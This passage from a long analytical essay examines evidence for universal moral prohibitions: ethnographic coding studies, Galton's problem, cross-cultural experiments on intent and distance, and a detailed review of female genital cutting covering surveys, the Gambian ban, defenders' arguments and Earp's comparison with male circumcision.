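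| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fair division | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The model overestimates how common most of the values are, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. It matched the human coders about 80 per cent of the time, but mostly on paragraphs where the value was absent. For family values, the coders marked 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The model flagged 110 of these and wrongly flagged another 469. Its agreement with the coders, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.08 to 0.25. Alfano and colleagues argue that the errors are probably similar in both groups of societies, and that the values are therefore about as common in the 196 new societies as in the original 60.

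A more serious limitation for anyone citing the 256 societies as evidence of universal morality is that the method can't tell approval from disapproval. "Helping your family is morally good" and "helping your family is morally bad" get the same score. The authors think this matters little because the coders had found approval in 99.9 per cent of cases, but that evidence of approval still comes from the 60 societies. The larger study adds evidence that ethnographers use the vocabulary of these seven values when they write about ethics in nearly every society.

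The authors also read some of the paragraphs and found apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of aggressive bravery. Another reported that the Navajo recognise no moral obligation to return a favour, though a third described them as careful to repay every debt. Among the Bedouin, taking an enemy's cattle was "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of". The authors suggest that such cases show values competing with one another. The Bedouin example also shows that a rule against theft may not protect people outside the group. The earlier study's coding instructions define respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a society of cattle raiders could count as one that condemns theft.

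### Galton's problem

Societies that borrowed a rule from one another, or inherited it from a common ancestor, are not separate data points. If 60 villages forbid the same thing because they all took the rule from one missionary, they count as one case of agreement rather than 60. This is called Galton's problem, after the scientist Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s in response to a survey of marriage customs by the anthropologist Edward Tylor.

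Agreement between societies can be much less surprising if they copied their rules from a common source. Suppose each society has an even chance of adopting a certain rule. If 60 societies decide independently, the chance that all of them adopt it is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or less than one in a quintillion, so such agreement would call for a special explanation. If the 60 societies belong to six families, and the members of each family copied a single original, the chance is 1 in 2⁶, or 1 in 64. That is unusual, but not enough to justify revising one's metaethics.

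Curry and colleagues chose their sample of 60 societies because its designers had spread it across regions to make the societies more independent of one another, but they admit that this does not completely solve the problem. Alfano and colleagues used every society in the archive that had suitable paragraphs. This gave them a larger sample, but the additional societies were not chosen for their independence, so the 256 societies may not provide much more independent evidence than the 60.

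The observers weren't fully independent either. The archive consists mostly of books and articles written in English by outsiders to the societies they describe. Half of the sources in the first study appeared after 1967, by which time missionaries, traders and colonial courts had reached most of the peoples concerned. Because societies can borrow rules from each other, the number that share a rule is weak evidence of how many arrived at it on their own. Borrowing doesn't show that a rule is mistaken, since a society may adopt a rule because it sees the point of it.

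### The Hopi and their birds

Some philosophers have looked for the opposite kind of evidence, a moral disagreement that survives when both sides accept the same facts. The American philosopher Richard Brandt did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona and published *Hopi Ethics* in 1954. He learned that Hopi children caught small birds, tied strings to their legs and played with them so roughly that the birds usually died. The adults he asked didn't seriously object. Brandt looked for a difference in belief that might explain this, such as the Hopi thinking that birds feel no pain or that animals are compensated after death. He found none, and concluded that the Hopi and white Americans probably had a basic difference in attitude to animal suffering.

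Michele Moody-Adams criticised this conclusion in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). To show that a disagreement is basic, an investigator must establish that both sides understand the act the same way, including what it means in each community. She doubts that an outsider can establish this by questioning some informants, and she rejects the assumption that a culture has a single moral view for them to report. Her warning is sound, but it applies equally to agreement. If Brandt couldn't be sure that the Hopi and his American readers were judging the same act, coders who read two ethnographers' accounts of "respect" can't be sure that the two peoples are praising the same thing.

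The Americans may not have been very different, since many of them hooked fish for sport and let their children do so. Brandt's case may be a disagreement about which animals one may hurt for fun, which is still a moral disagreement but a narrower one than he supposed.

### Accidents and excuses

People can agree that an act is bad but disagree about whether to blame the person who did it. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz, Crittenden and colleagues (2016) presented the same short stories to people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. In one story a man puts insecticide into a local water source, either knowing it is poison or believing it is safe. In another he takes a stranger's bag from a market, either on purpose or because it looks like his own.

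People in Los Angeles treated a reasonable mistake as an almost complete excuse. People in most of the other societies did not, and in some they judged the man who poisoned the water by mistake to be nearly or exactly as bad as one who did it deliberately. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) cites similar evidence from a survey of ethnographic records, in which 16 of 38 societies had at least one rule that imposed the same penalty, usually for a death, whether or not the offender meant to cause the harm.

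The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, doubts that the answers to the stories are comparable. Notions like "bad person" and "punishment" may not match across languages. On Yasawa, an island in Fiji, participants gave much the same mild rating to every act, intentional or not. Sperber suggests they may have thought it proper to keep pointing to the middle of the scale. He adds that the theft in the story takes place between strangers, while on Yasawa nearly everyone knows everyone else.

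Clark Barrett answered in the comments that he and his colleagues had chosen breadth over depth, and that it was better to publish careful data without an explanation than to make one up. He conceded that some or even all of the variation, which the paper's title calls "fundamental", might come from differences in how people interpreted the stories.

Barrett later moved towards a more universalist position. With the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe, he argued that the importance of intentions varies mainly between situations, not between whole cultures. In the 2016 data, societies' differences over particular stories accounted for about twice as much variation as any general tendency of a society to ignore intentions, and every society accepted some excuses, including self-defence. In parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related,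 but they distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose. So the principle that reasons matter may well be universal, even though societies disagree about when they matter. People who all condemn a practice like genital cutting can therefore still disagree considerably about how to judge the parents, who usually mean well.

### Long ago, far away and with permission

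An act can also seem less bad when it happens somewhere else. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) questioned 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and urban California. Participants rated the acts in seven stories, including a theft, a rape, a man who beats his wife without provocation and a man who bribes a witness so that an innocent person is punished. They used a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated each act again as if a local authority had called it "not bad", as if it had happened long ago, and as if it had happened far away in another society.

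On average across the stories, 95 per cent of participants initially rated the act as bad or extremely bad. This is some of the most direct evidence of shared condemnation in what people say they believe, because the researchers asked individuals in their own languages and didn't depend on an ethnographer's summary. But distance in time and distance in space both weakened the condemnation in all seven societies, and an authority's approval clearly weakened it in four. The Ukrainian villagers changed their ratings most and the Yasawans least, with the Californians in between. The researchers had predicted on evolutionary grounds that condemnation would weaken, because condemning a neighbour can protect your reputation and deter people from harming you, while condemning a stranger in another century does neither.

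Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. Only a minority of participants softened their judgement, and only a minority went from calling an act wrong to calling it acceptable. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that they had predicted only that judgements would tend to soften, not that they would reverse. Among participants who changed their ratings, those who became more lenient outnumbered those who became harsher by more than four to one for authority, nine to one for the past and eleven to one for distant places.

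Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. The tilt seems well supported as a claim about psychology. As evidence about universal prohibitions, it matters more that most people condemned the act just as strongly when it happened in another society, as Piazza and Sousa stress. That is somewhat encouraging for critics of relativism. It is less encouraging that an authority's approval is enough to soften some people's judgement of serious harm, since adults who hurt children often have such approval from elders, clergy or the heads of institutions.

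The stories limit how far the result extends. None of the victims is a child, and the researchers deliberately chose clear injustices. The husband beats his wife "without provocation", which removes the excuse a violent husband is most likely to offer. The 95 per cent figure might have been much lower if the story had said that she disobeyed him, or if it had described a father beating a disobedient son.

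## Female genital cutting: who condemns it, who defends it and why

Almost all governments condemn female genital cutting, but opinion is divided in the countries where it is common, and in some of them most women have told surveyors that they want it to continue. Whether condemnation is nearly universal depends on whether one looks at laws, stated beliefs or behaviour.

### A consensus of governments

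In December 2012 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution urging states to condemn the practice and to pass and enforce laws against it. The African states submitted the draft, which counts against the claim that the prohibition is a Western imposition. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, meaning that no state asked for a vote. Consensus is weaker evidence than a roll call in which every government voted yes, and such resolutions aren't binding.

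National laws have also mostly moved towards prohibition. In the allAfrica opinion piece *Gambia* (2026), Inés Pousadela calls prohibition "the norm rather than the exception". Djibouti and Guinea wrote bans into their constitutions in 2025, and in June 2026 Colombia became the first Latin American country to pass a ban. There are still exceptions. In July 2025 a West African regional court found Sierra Leone in breach of its international obligations for not criminalising cutting.

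These laws are poor evidence of what populations think. A 2018 survey found that 95 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 in Guinea, where the constitution now forbids cutting, had undergone it. Pousadela counts only 711 court cases in 2025. Galton's problem is also acute here, because the laws are not independent of one another. Many governments passed them during the same decades of campaigning by the same UN agencies and donors.

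### What people in practising countries say

More than 230 million girls and women alive today have undergone cutting, and another 4.5 million girls were at risk in 2026, according to *Over four million girls still at risk of female genital mutilation* (UNICEF, 2026), a joint statement by the heads of six UN bodies. UNICEF published the 230 million figure in 2024, placing about 144 million of these girls and women in Africa, 80 million in Asia and 6 million in the Middle East. Its estimate has risen from 125 million in 2013 because populations have grown and UNICEF has added countries, notably Indonesia. The share of girls who undergo cutting in the affected countries has nevertheless fallen from one in two to one in three since 1990.

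The total doesn't show how many people approve of the practice, since most of these women had no say in it and many now oppose it. Campaigners have found evidence of cutting in 94 countries, according to End FGM EU's *New report finds female genital mutilation/cutting in 94 countries* (2025), but we can't infer that the remaining countries condemn it. People there may never have thought about it, and a society has no prohibition on a custom that nobody there has heard of.

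Opinion surveys are more useful. According to the UN statement, nearly two-thirds of the population in countries where the practice is prevalent support ending it. Pousadela estimates that this is around 400 million people, which leaves roughly 200 million who don't say they want it to end. A solid majority therefore opposes cutting, but condemnation is far from near-universal.

The average also hides large differences between countries, and between women and men. The table shows the percentage who want the practice to end. The Gambian figures come from a 2019-20 household survey published by The DHS Program, which helps countries run such surveys. The rest come from a UNICEF release about a decade old, which the University of Toledo reposted as *Majority of men and women oppose Female Genital Mutilation in countries*.

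| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All countries with data | 67% | 63% |
| The Gambia | 46% | 42% |
| Sierra Leone | 23% | 40% |
| Guinea | 21% | 38% |

In Guinea and Sierra Leone, men were more likely than women to oppose the practice. This is evidence against the view that men simply impose the custom on unwilling women, though it doesn't show that women are free to refuse it. Women's opposition was far higher in Benin, Ghana and Tanzania, where surveys up to 2013 found that more than 90 per cent of women wanted cutting to end. Only a minority in those countries practises it, so much of the opposition comes from people whose families never had the custom.

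The Gambian tables show the same pattern within one small country. Among women who had undergone cutting, 61 per cent wanted the practice to continue and 32 per cent wanted it to end. Among women who hadn't, 5 per cent wanted it to continue. Support was 67 per cent among Mandinka women and 4 per cent among Wollof women, although both groups live under the same law and mostly share a religion. The disagreement among Gambians is largely between communities.

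Survey answers may not be sincere. Francesca Moneti, a child protection specialist at UNICEF, said when the older figures came out that people often hide their wish to end the practice because they think their communities would not accept them without it. Where cutting is a crime, supporters also have a reason to hide their view. The first bias makes surveys overstate support and the second makes them understate it, and nobody knows which is larger.

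According to UNICEF, in countries where at least half of women have undergone cutting, the share of women who want it to stop doubled from 27 to 54 per cent in two decades. This trend may support the historical version of the convergence argument, which starts from growing agreement, but it doesn't support the claim that people already agree.

### The Gambian ban

The Gambia, a mostly Muslim country in West Africa, banned cutting in 2015 and has come close to reversing the ban. In *Inside the campaign that stopped The Gambia reversing its FGM ban*, the Gambian campaigner Isatou Touray (2026) writes that President Yahya Jammeh introduced the law without a serious plan for enforcing it, that many Gambians associated it with his dictatorship, and that almost nothing changed for years. She reports that in August 2023 a court convicted three women of cutting eight girls, all under five. The law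 allows up to three years in prison, but the court fined each woman 15,000 dalasis, up to half a year's income in rural areas, with a year in prison if she couldn't pay.

A prominent imam paid the fines, and a member of the National Assembly brought a bill to repeal the ban. The bill's supporters argued that cutting is Islamic, that the ban was a Western imposition and that Gambians should be free to practise their faith. In March 2024, 42 members voted to advance the bill. In July the Assembly rejected it by 34 votes to 19, so at least 23 of the members who had voted to advance it did not vote for it again.

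The difference between the two votes may not reflect a change in moral values, because members can vote to send a bill to committee without wanting to pass it. Between the votes, campaigners lobbied members directly and brought survivors to testify. They also obtained an opinion from Al-Azhar University in Cairo, a leading centre of Islamic scholarship, that Islam doesn't require cutting. Touray took the matter to the UN Human Rights Council, so legislators may have been responding to pressure from abroad as well as to the evidence. Either vote count would be a crude measure of what Gambian society as a whole believes. The ban never lapsed, so a critic of relativism who counted national positions would have counted The Gambia as condemning cutting throughout.

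The bill's supporters then challenged the ban in the Supreme Court, arguing that it restricts their freedom to follow their religion and culture. In July 2026 five judges heard the state's defence. Mustapha Bittaye, chief medical director of the country's main teaching hospital, testified that cutting is associated with infections, complications in childbirth and maternal deaths, according to The Point's *Gender Analysis* (2026). The case was still pending on 3 August 2026, according to Pousadela, and cutting was still illegal on 19 August, according to allAfrica's *Gambian Women Tell of Lifelong Pain After FGM* (2026).

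Women's stated views on cutting changed faster than the practice. The DHS Program's *Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting (FGM/C) in The Gambia* shows that women's support for continuing it fell from 65 per cent in 2013 to 46 per cent in 2019-20. Nearly all of the change came from women who had undergone cutting, among whom support fell from 84 to 61 per cent. Some of them may have become more careful about what they told an interviewer, since 89 per cent of women knew that the practice was now illegal. The share of women who had been cut hardly moved, from 75 to 73 per cent, but this is weak evidence about the ban's effect because most of them were small children long before it. Figures for young girls would be better evidence, but they depend on mothers being willing to report a crime.

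Touray says the law has driven the practice underground and led families to cut girls at younger ages, because they expect the wound to heal faster and leave less evidence. In August 2025 a one-month-old girl bled to death. A court later acquitted three women charged over her death.

### Do the two sides disagree about facts?

Descriptive relativism is true only if people differ in their basic moral judgements, so it matters why they support or oppose the practice. Respondents to the Gambian survey could give more than one reason for their view. Percentages in the upper half of the table are of people who wanted cutting to continue, and those in the lower half are of people who wanted it to end.

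| Reason | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| **For continuing** | | |
| Religious obligation | 59% | 63% |
| Tradition or culture | 45% | 34% |
| Part of womanhood | 18% | 6% |
| Reduces promiscuity | 11% | 25% |
| Hygiene | 10% | 8% |
| Makes childbirth easier | 10% | 3% |
| **For ending** | | |
| Harmful practice | 45% | 43% |
| Complicates childbirth | 36% | 24% |
| Painful or unsatisfying sex | 24% | 17% |
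| Bad for health | 23% | 29% |
| Illegal | 10% | 6% |
| Not a religious obligation | 9% | 22% |

Some supporters of female genital cutting think that it makes childbirth easier, while many opponents think that it makes childbirth harder. Both sides want women to survive childbirth. Their disagreement here is about fact, and medical evidence could settle it.

Religion is the most common reason for continuing. In the same survey, the Gambia Bureau of Statistics and ICF's *2019-20 Gambia Demographic and Health Survey* (2021), 53 per cent of women and 47 per cent of men believed that their religion requires cutting. Touray answers that the Quran doesn't mention the practice and that no authentic hadith, or report of the Prophet's words and deeds, promotes it. Some jurists have taught otherwise, especially in the Shafi'i school of Islamic law. The two sides disagree about what God has commanded,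 but campaigners who travel to Cairo for a ruling evidently think a real command would matter, and so do the people they hope to persuade.

Religious belief doesn't fully explain women's views on cutting, though. About 53 per cent of women thought that religion requires it and only 46 per cent wanted it to continue, so at least 7 in every 100 thought it was required but didn't say they wanted it to continue. They may have been undecided or thought that something else mattered more. Correcting a belief about scripture would not by itself tell us how they weigh a religious duty against a girl's pain.

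When people defend cutting as a way to prevent promiscuity, they and their opponents may agree on the facts. A man who wants cutting to continue because it reduces women's desire and a woman who wants it to end because it spoils sex could agree about its effects but disagree about whether they are a benefit or an injury. Appeals to womanhood are similar, since no medical study could refute them.

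Supporters of repeal have also begun to argue that families should be free to choose. The Point's *FGM and Consent in The Gambia* (2026) replies that parents' authority exists to protect a child's interests and doesn't extend to removing healthy tissue. The dispute is partly about whether cutting does harm and partly about how far parents may go when other people think they are mistaken. People who agree about the medical evidence can still disagree about the second question.

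So the disagreement is partly about facts and partly about values. The survey can't measure how much is due to each, because the reasons people give may not be why they hold their view. For example, someone brought up with the practice may mention religion because it is the most respectable reason available.

### Ahmadu and Shweder

Some defenders of cutting are neither ignorant nor afraid, although much of the philosophical literature describes its supporters that way. Fuambai Ahmadu, an anthropologist from a Kono family of Sierra Leone, grew up in the United States and travelled to Sierra Leone as an adult to join Bondo, the women's society whose initiation includes cutting. She described the experience in her 2000 essay *Rites and Wrongs*.

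Ahmadu argues that outsiders misunderstand what the operation means, though she doesn't deny that it hurt. She writes that among the Kono, women run the initiation that makes a girl into a woman, and a parallel rite makes a boy into a man. In her account, the Kono regard the clitoris as a masculine remnant, so they see its removal as completing a female body rather than damaging it. She sees the society's senior women as powerful, says that men respect their authority, and rejects the idea that they act on behalf of men. She had sexual experience before her initiation and reports that cutting did not reduce her pleasure. She also thinks that campaigns against "mutilation" harm women by teaching them to see themselves as damaged.

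Richard Shweder, the anthropologist who complained that "What about FGM?" had become a debate-stopper, argues that parents who arrange cutting love their children and believe they are improving them. He says many women who have been cut regard uncut genitals as ugly or unclean, much as Western readers recoil from cut ones. He also maintains that activists have exaggerated the medical harm. He is not a relativist in the sense defined earlier, because he thinks there are genuine goods that people everywhere can recognise. But he thinks there are many of these goods, that they conflict, and that no society can have them all.

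The medical part of Shweder's case relies partly on a survey of 1,348 women in a rural area of the Gambia, published by Linda Morison and colleagues in 2001. Clinicians examined the women instead of relying on their memories. Genital herpes and bacterial vaginosis, a common infection, were more frequent among women who had undergone cutting. Several conditions that campaigners often list, including infertility and painful sex, were not significantly more frequent. That is a fair reason to doubt some of those lists, but a survey of living women can't count girls who died, and this one didn't cover the danger of the operation itself.

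The best-known evidence on childbirth came later and supports the opponents. In 2006 a World Health Organization study group reported on 28,393 women who gave birth at 28 hospitals and clinics in six African countries. Babies whose mothers had undergone the type of cutting most common in The Gambia were about 32 per cent more likely to die around the time of birth than babies of uncut mothers. For the most extensive type, which narrows the vaginal opening, the figure was 55 per cent. The study was observational and covered only women who reached a hospital or clinic, but it leaves little support for the belief that cutting makes delivery easier.

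Ahmadu's argument fits the initiation of women and older girls much better than the cutting of very young children. She chose initiation as an adult, and her defence depends on what a girl learns from it and who she becomes. In The Gambia, 65 per cent of women who had been cut were under five at the time, and mothers reported that 22 per cent of all girls up to 14 had been cut before their first birthday. An infant can't learn anything from a rite of passage, so a Gambian mother who values the cut as a sign of belonging needs a different defence from Ahmadu's.

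Women from the same communities reject both the defence and the practice. Touray has campaigned against cutting in The Gambia for decades. Rugiatu Turay, who was cut as a girl in Sierra Leone, organises Bondo ceremonies that keep the teaching and celebration but leave out the cutting. Her approach suggests that what Ahmadu values can survive without the operation, though Ahmadu could answer that the cutting gives the rite its meaning. In Colombia, Emberá Indigenous women, whose own community practises cutting, led the campaign for the ban.

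Neither side gives the other a fair hearing. Ahmadu complains that campaigners treat women like her as victims who can't judge for themselves. Opponents run greater risks. The Point's *From the TRRC to the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Gambian women who spoke publicly about their experience met intimidation and ridicule, and Touray says that some survivors who had been ready to testify to the Assembly decided not to. Public opinion in a practising community is therefore hard to observe, even for people who live there.

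### A custom that families cannot leave alone

Parents might also have a daughter cut while wishing they didn't have to. The American political scientist Gerry Mackie gave the best-known account of this idea in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996). He compared infibulation, the form of cutting that narrows the vaginal opening, with Chinese footbinding, which lasted about a thousand years and then disappeared from many places within a generation. In Dingxian, a conservative rural county south of Beijing, 99 per cent of women had bound feet in 1889, but by 1919 people had practically stopped binding girls' feet.

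Mackie explained both customs as conventions of the marriage market. Each family follows the custom because the others do, just as drivers keep to the side of the road that other drivers use. Suppose a good marriage for a daughter is worth 10 to her family, and the harm from cutting, including pain and danger, subtracts 4. A cut daughter can marry anyone, so her family ends up with 10 − 4 = 6. An uncut daughter can marry only into families that have given up the custom, so if a share *p* of families have done so, her family can expect 10*p*.

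If nobody else has stopped, a family that stops alone gets 0 instead of 6. A family does better by stopping only when 10*p* is greater than 6, which means more than 60 per cent of families have already stopped. Below that point families gradually return to cutting, and above it the remaining families stop too. (The numbers are invented, but any similar ones would also give a tipping point.) All families would be better off if they stopped together, since each would get 10, but no family can bring this about alone.

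The Chinese reformers solved this problem by having members of their associations pledge not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, which created a group of families whose children could marry one another. Mackie predicted that public pledges could end genital cutting in the same way. In 1997, after a course run by the organisation Tostan, women in the Senegalese village of Malicounda Bambara publicly declared that they had given up the practice. Thousands of communities have since made similar declarations. Pousadela cites findings by a UN programme that cutting falls most sharply where communities deliberate and then commit publicly. But communities willing to make a declaration may already be turning against the practice, so this is not a clean test of Mackie's theory.

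The theory also explains why false beliefs about cutting can last. Mackie described a "belief trap", a belief that seems too risky to test. A mother who has heard that an uncut girl will be barren or will endanger her babies can find out whether this is true only by risking her daughter's future. If everyone around her reasons the same way, there are no uncut women nearby to show that the belief is false.

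Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues tested the theory in 45 communities in the state of Gezira, Sudan, and published the results in 2015 as *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*. If families are trapped in a convention, nearly everyone in a community should cut or nearly everyone should not, because anything in between is unstable. Asking parents directly would have invited false answers, so the researchers recorded how many new schoolgirls had henna on their feet. Families there commonly have girls cut around the time they start school and decorate the girls' feet with henna for the occasion.

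Communities' estimated rates of cutting were spread between low and high, with no gap where a tipping point should have been. Families that cut lived alongside families that didn't. Efferson and colleagues concluded that the simple coordination model is wrong for these communities, and that programmes designed to push a community past a tipping point may fail there.

This is strong evidence against the example with the 10 and the 4, in which all families are alike and marry within one community, but weaker evidence against the general idea that families influence one another. If some families care far more than others about marriage prospects or health, a community can settle with some families cutting and others not. A village may also contain several groups that don't intermarry, each with its own convention. Its overall rate would then be intermediate even if nearly all families cut in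 some groups and almost none did in others. In The Gambia, for example, a combined figure hides a wide gap between Mandinka and Wollof opinion.

Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues found in 2011 that marriage mattered less in The Gambia and Senegal than Mackie supposed, and that women there spoke more about their relationships with other women. An uncut wife who married into a practising family could face ridicule and lose the support of older women in the household, so cutting gave a young woman access to a network of women. If so, a family still can't easily stop alone, but the reason has more to do with other women than with marriage. The finding is also consistent with Ahmadu's view that women, more than men, maintain the practice.

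In 2016 Vogt, Efferson and colleagues reported experiments that used the disagreement they had found within communities. They made four versions of a feature-length film about an extended Sudanese family. One had no plot about cutting. In the other three, relatives argued over whether to cut the family's girls. One argument was about health and religious values, one was about marriage prospects, and one covered both. The larger experiment involved nearly 8,000 people in 127 communities. To measure attitudes without asking for opinions, the researchers used an implicit association test, which records how quickly people pair cut or uncut girls with good or bad words.

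The films improved attitudes to uncut girls, and the version that combined both arguments had the most lasting effect. The researchers measured associations, not whether anyone later left a daughter uncut, so the result is weak evidence about conduct, but it is relevant to the question about values. The arguments came from Sudanese characters rather than foreigners, and these characters cared about their children's health, faith and marriages. Their arguments were enough to change some viewers' attitudes, as one would expect if many supporters and opponents share many values.

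### What is left of the premise

A critic of relativism can truthfully say that nearly all societies condemn female genital cutting only if "societies" means governments. In the countries where it is prevalent, about a third of people don't say that it should end, and in some communities a clear majority support it. Some supporters hold false beliefs about childbirth, and others may be following a custom they would gladly abandon if their neighbours did. Neither explanation fits Ahmadu, who has a doctorate and chose initiation for herself.

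A more general rule, that parents should not seriously harm their daughters without a good reason, is a better candidate for a universal prohibition. Nearly everyone in this dispute argues as if it were true, and hardly anyone defends cutting by saying that a girl's welfare doesn't matter. Opponents cite bleeding and dangerous births, supporters cite a daughter's purity and her place among other women, and the families in Mackie's model cut their daughters because they fear what will happen to the girls otherwise.

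This agreement gives Kopelman and Rachels the common aim that their arguments need. But like agreement about "abuse", it settles little, because the two sides still differ over whether cutting is a serious harm, and over whether chastity, belonging or obedience to God could be a good enough reason for it. Better medical evidence should narrow the first disagreement, but it can't establish how much sexual pleasure is worth compared with belonging. A critic who wants to show that the remaining supporters are mistaken will need a moral argument, because Ahmadu could accept the general rule as readily as Touray.

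## Whether the condemnation of genital cutting is consistent

Opponents of genital cutting argue that it is wrong because it hurts, removes healthy tissue, meets no medical need and is done without the girl's consent. Critics reply that the same reasons count against other operations on children's genitals, above all the circumcision of boys, which most governments permit. If the critics are right, governments may have agreed to condemn a custom foreign to the most powerful of them without agreeing on any principle that makes it wrong.

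### What the official definition covers

WHO's *Female genital mutilation* (2025), a fact sheet, divides the practice into four types:

- Type 1 is the removal of some or all of the clitoral glans, which is the external part of the clitoris, or of the fold of skin around it.
- Type 2 is the removal of some or all of the glans and the inner folds of the vulva, sometimes with the outer folds as well.
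- Type 3, or infibulation, narrows the vaginal opening. The cutter repositions the inner or outer folds to form a seal, sometimes with stitches.
- Type 4 is any other harmful procedure for non-medical purposes, such as pricking, piercing, scraping or burning.

The World Health Organization (WHO) numbers the types of female genital cutting, but not in order of severity. Type 4 includes a ritual nick, common in parts of Indonesia and Malaysia, that draws a little blood and leaves no permanent change. Infibulation (Type 3) is the most severe form and makes up about a tenth of cases, according to estimates that Earp cites. WHO accepts that the risks rise with severity, but it condemns every type, even when a health worker does the cutting.

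The official definition covers only procedures done for "non-medical reasons", a phrase that can also describe cosmetic surgery. Cosmetic surgeons in Western countries trim the labia of women and teenagers who dislike how theirs look, and the result can be anatomically the same as some Type 2 cutting. In 2008 the UN agencies acknowledged that some cosmetic surgery fits their definition, and said they had kept it broad to avoid loopholes. Earp recounts that the British government, when drafting a ban in 1985, admitted that no precise anatomical definition would allow cosmetic surgery and exclude the traditional practice. The law therefore permitted operations for the sake of a patient's mental health, but ruled out distress that came from a belief that custom or ritual required the operation. A girl could qualify for surgery if she was miserable because her body didn't match British fashions,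 but not if the reason was her community's customs.

### The same reasons, applied elsewhere

The philosopher and bioethicist Brian Earp takes each reason in the 2008 UN statement and asks whether the people who give it accept it in other cases.

A nick under anaesthetic hurts no more than many ordinary childhood injuries, while some boys' initiations hurt a great deal. Nelson Mandela recalled that Xhosa boys in South Africa had to bear circumcision in silence and without anaesthetic. By a conservative count, 400 boys died after traditional circumcisions in two of the country's nine provinces between 2008 and 2014. The UN agencies had taken no position against such rites when Earp wrote, so they evidently didn't think extreme pain was enough to justify a worldwide prohibition.

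The table applies the other three reasons to typical cases of five procedures. The fourth row concerns intersex children, who are born with sex characteristics that don't fit the usual male or female pattern. Surgeons sometimes operate on them in infancy to make them look more typical.

| Procedure | Removes healthy tissue? | Medically necessary? | Patient consents? | Treated as FGM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
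| Ritual nick of a girl | No | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Infibulation of a girl | Usually | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Circumcision of a baby boy | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Appearance surgery on an intersex baby | Usually | Often not | No | No |
| Cosmetic labial surgery at 16 | Yes | Rarely | Yes, with a parent's permission | No |

These three reasons apply to the circumcision of a baby boy as much as to the nick, and the circumcision, unlike the nick, removes tissue. So if the reasons make the nick wrong, they make the circumcision wrong too.

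Defenders of the practice can point to health benefits. The 2008 statement says that circumcision lowers men's risk of acquiring HIV by about 60 per cent. Earp answers that the evidence comes from adult volunteers in Africa and doesn't show that circumcising newborns has the same effect. A man who wants the protection can also choose the operation for himself.

In 1996 Somali mothers in Seattle asked a hospital to nick their daughters instead of the more extensive cutting the girls would probably undergo otherwise. The hospital at first told them that in America only boys are circumcised. Its doctors later agreed to a nick that would remove no tissue, under anaesthetic and with the girls' consent. Opponents sent hate mail and death threats for weeks, and the plan collapsed. Two Somali professionals later said it hadn't occurred to them that a pinprick could be illegal in a country where doctors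 could lawfully circumcise their sons.

### From best interests to consent

Earp responds by looking for a principle that applies equally to all these operations, not by accepting the cutting of girls. The UN agencies permit surgery on a girl's genitals for medical reasons, so they can't think that a child's body is inviolable. Suppose a child has gangrene in her leg and only amputation will stop the infection. Earp argues that nearly everyone would allow it, because it serves her interests overall and can't wait until she is old enough to decide. If so, her interests justify the operation, whether or not it counts as medicine. Most people also let parents choose braces that only improve a child's looks, even though braces hurt and carry some risk of infection. Earp calls anything that promotes a child's overall well-being an *enhancement*, and thinks that people in every culture would agree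 that parents may enhance their children.

They probably would, but only because the principle leaves open what a child's well-being consists in. Parents who arrange cutting believe that they are enhancing their daughters. Earp therefore adds a rule for disputed cases. It is better to wait until the child can decide if:

- the intervention is irreversible
- it can wait without losing too much of what makes it valuable
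- reasonably well-informed people in the society disagree about whether it is a benefit at all.

Earp suggests that, to meet the last condition, the benefit should be as uncontroversial as that of medically necessary surgery. Infant circumcision in the United States fares poorly by this standard. It is permanent, it can usually wait, and tens of thousands of men resent it enough that they are trying to replace what they lost by stretching the remaining skin. But Earp concedes that the standard might also permit some minor, hygienic cutting of girls in a society where informed people agreed about its value. He finds this conclusion unpalatable but can't rule it out. He applies the same principle everywhere and only the circumstances vary, so his position isn't relativism.

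The rule has two weaknesses. A Jewish father who believes that God commands circumcision on the eighth day will deny that it can wait, so the second condition brings back the religious disagreement that the rule was meant to avoid. The third condition makes a girl's protection depend on whether other people object. Earp requires a free flow of information, but where women face intimidation for speaking against cutting, a lack of open controversy is poor evidence that people agree.

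A principle based on the child's own consent avoids the second weakness. Earp favoured one for Western societies in 2016, and in *Against legalising female 'circumcision' of minors* (2022) he opposed permitting the practice on girls. *Medically unnecessary genital cutting and the rights of the child* (2019), which Earp co-wrote as part of the Brussels Collaboration on Bodily Integrity, argues that the reasons against cutting girls are compelling but do not apply only to girls. The same group's *Genital Modifications in Prepubescent Minors* (2024) distinguishes voluntary from non-voluntary procedures. It describes a near-universal ethical consensus in richer countries that clinicians may not perform any non-voluntary genital procedure on a non-intersex girl unless her physical health strictly requires it. The group would extend that protection to boys and intersex children. Its argument rests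 on clinicians' professional duties, so it leaves aside religious circumcision outside healthcare, which is perhaps the hardest case.

### Are the operations really comparable?

Many people would answer that cutting girls is much worse than cutting boys. Earp quotes a writer who claimed in 1994 that the male equivalent of female circumcision is castration. He replies that most of the clitoris lies beneath the skin, that no customary form of cutting removes all of it, and that many women who have been cut report satisfying sexual lives. He accepts that removing sensitive tissue makes sexual problems more likely.

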